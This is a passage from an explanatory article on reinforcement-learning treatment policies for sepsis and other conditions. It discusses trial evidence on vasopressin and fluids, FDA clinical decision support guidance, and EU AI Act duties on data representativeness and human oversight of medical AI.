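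The trial's result weakens a broader conclusion that some readers drew from OVISS, that starting vasopressin earlier improves outcomes. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah said OVISS did not show that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians, but she took it to show that "outcomes are better when vasopressin is started earlier". The trial did not test the OVISS rule itself, which could still help if it identified the right patients, even if earlier vasopressin doesn't help on average.

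The trial may have been too small to be conclusive. If the odds ratio of 0.81 from OVISS reflected a real treatment effect, a death rate of 40% would fall to about 35%. A trial of 2,050 patients would have roughly a 65% chance of detecting that drop, before allowing for the grouping of patients by hospital. The trial's negative result is therefore evidence against a benefit of this size, but does not rule one out by itself.

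Trials also give little support to the AI Clinician's general preference for less fluid and more vasopressor. Nguyen and colleagues describe an intensive care trial in which restricting fluid did not reduce deaths. In another trial, emergency patients who received less fluid and earlier vasopressors had about the same death rate as those who received more fluid. These trials tested strategies for whole groups, not a policy that varies the dose between patients.

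A third trial, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, tested a more individual approach. Doctors gave extra fluid only to patients whose circulation responded to it, and patients treated this way needed organ support for less time. A doctor can read this rule, and it depends on the patient's own response rather than on resemblance to past patients. It might therefore spare the man with pneumonia unnecessary fluid even though nobody recorded his heart failure.

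Researchers are developing ways to run such trials through hospital software. In a pilot study at the Cleveland Clinic, they plan to enrol 300 patients and use prompts in the electronic record system to assign them to early or usual vasopressin, according to DecenTrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. If the prompts produce a clear difference in when the two groups receive the drug, hospitals could use the same approach to test a learned rule.

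*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial of a mobile system that encourages physical activity, a setting where mistakes are less dangerous. Promising tools can still fail to improve outcomes. In a Kenyan trial described in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Shows No Benefit Over Standard Care* (Pkhakadze, 2026), decision support from ChatGPT-4o did not significantly reduce treatment failure within 14 days.

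### When US regulators review a policy

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The law excludes decision-support software for health professionals if it meets four conditions. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets these conditions but is not binding.

One condition, which directly concerns readability, is that the software must let a clinician "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the clinician doesn't rely primarily on them. The table applies all four conditions to a readable tree for sepsis doses and to one for arthritis drugs, like the trees by Matsson and colleagues. The judgements in the table are interpretations of the guidance, not FDA decisions.

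| Condition for exclusion | Sepsis tree | Arthritis tree |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements | Probably not met | Probably met |
| Uses accepted medical information, such as diagnoses and single test results | Probably not met | Probably met |
| Supports a decision without directing it | Not met if it gives one specific dose | Met if it lists suitable drugs |
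| Clinician can independently review the basis | Not met, because the decision is urgent | Met only with enough supporting information |

The sepsis tree would be a medical device even if it were easy to read. The FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation, and notes that urgency increases automation bias. It also lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device.

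Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA has moved its objection to urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth, with little practical effect. The agency has not defined which decisions count as urgent, which could matter for fluid treatment on an ordinary ward. One of the FDA's examples of software that can qualify for exclusion uses daily blood tests to suggest several options for intravenous fluid.

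A printed tree would not satisfy the fourth condition by itself, even for arthritis. FDA recommends that developers also describe the training data, so that clinicians can judge whether the data represent their patients. Developers should report validation results, including groups in which performance is untested or varies widely, and the software should point out missing or unexpected values. In one example, a tool for planning follow-up after a mammogram fails the condition despite being trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, partly because its developers do not give clinicians details such as the patients' ethnicity and breast density. Without these details, clinicians cannot judge whether the results apply elsewhere.

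These recommendations would help a doctor recognise a patient unlike the cohort. But software that meets all four conditions is not a device, so it can reach clinicians without an FDA safety review. The exclusion relies on clinicians to judge the advice for themselves, and experiments on explanations give little reason to expect them to catch every error. Meeting the conditions therefore does not show that a policy is safe for a new population.

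For software that counts as a device, US law allows the manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan might cover retraining a sepsis policy on newer intensive care records. It is not meant to cover changes to the device's intended use, which could include extending the policy to emergency patients. Even an authorised update could make the policy worse for a small group of patients if the planned tests measured only average performance.

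### European duties on data and oversight

Medical software sold in the European Union must meet the Medical Device Regulation, which requires clinical evidence and monitoring after sale. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Industry groups wanted medical devices to follow only medical device legislation, but Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that lawmakers rejected this in a May 2026 compromise. Most AI medical devices will have to comply with both laws, apart from a narrow category that manufacturers can certify themselves.

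The high-risk duties do not apply yet, and the European Parliament has voted to postpone them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices and software-only devices among them. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service, the amended law also allows limits on the AI Act where it overlaps with similar AI requirements in medical-device law, so the exact duties could still change for some products.

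Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias and override them. A readable policy, such as a decision tree, makes some of this easier because a doctor can see which measurements led to a dose. But the tree doesn't show which kinds of patients it was never tested on, so a doctor with the authority to override a recommendation may still not know when to use it.

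Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, and to reflect the setting in which people will use it. Records from one Boston hospital might not be enough for a policy intended for Dutch emergency departments, even if the policy is interpretable.

Even representative data can contain little evidence about rare patients. If one patient in 500 is pregnant, a representative set of 10,000 includes about 20 pregnant patients, perhaps only two of whom received the recommended dose. The manufacturer could collect more records of pregnant patients or exclude these patients from the system's intended use. An exclusion would at least make clear to doctors that they should not rely on the policy for them.
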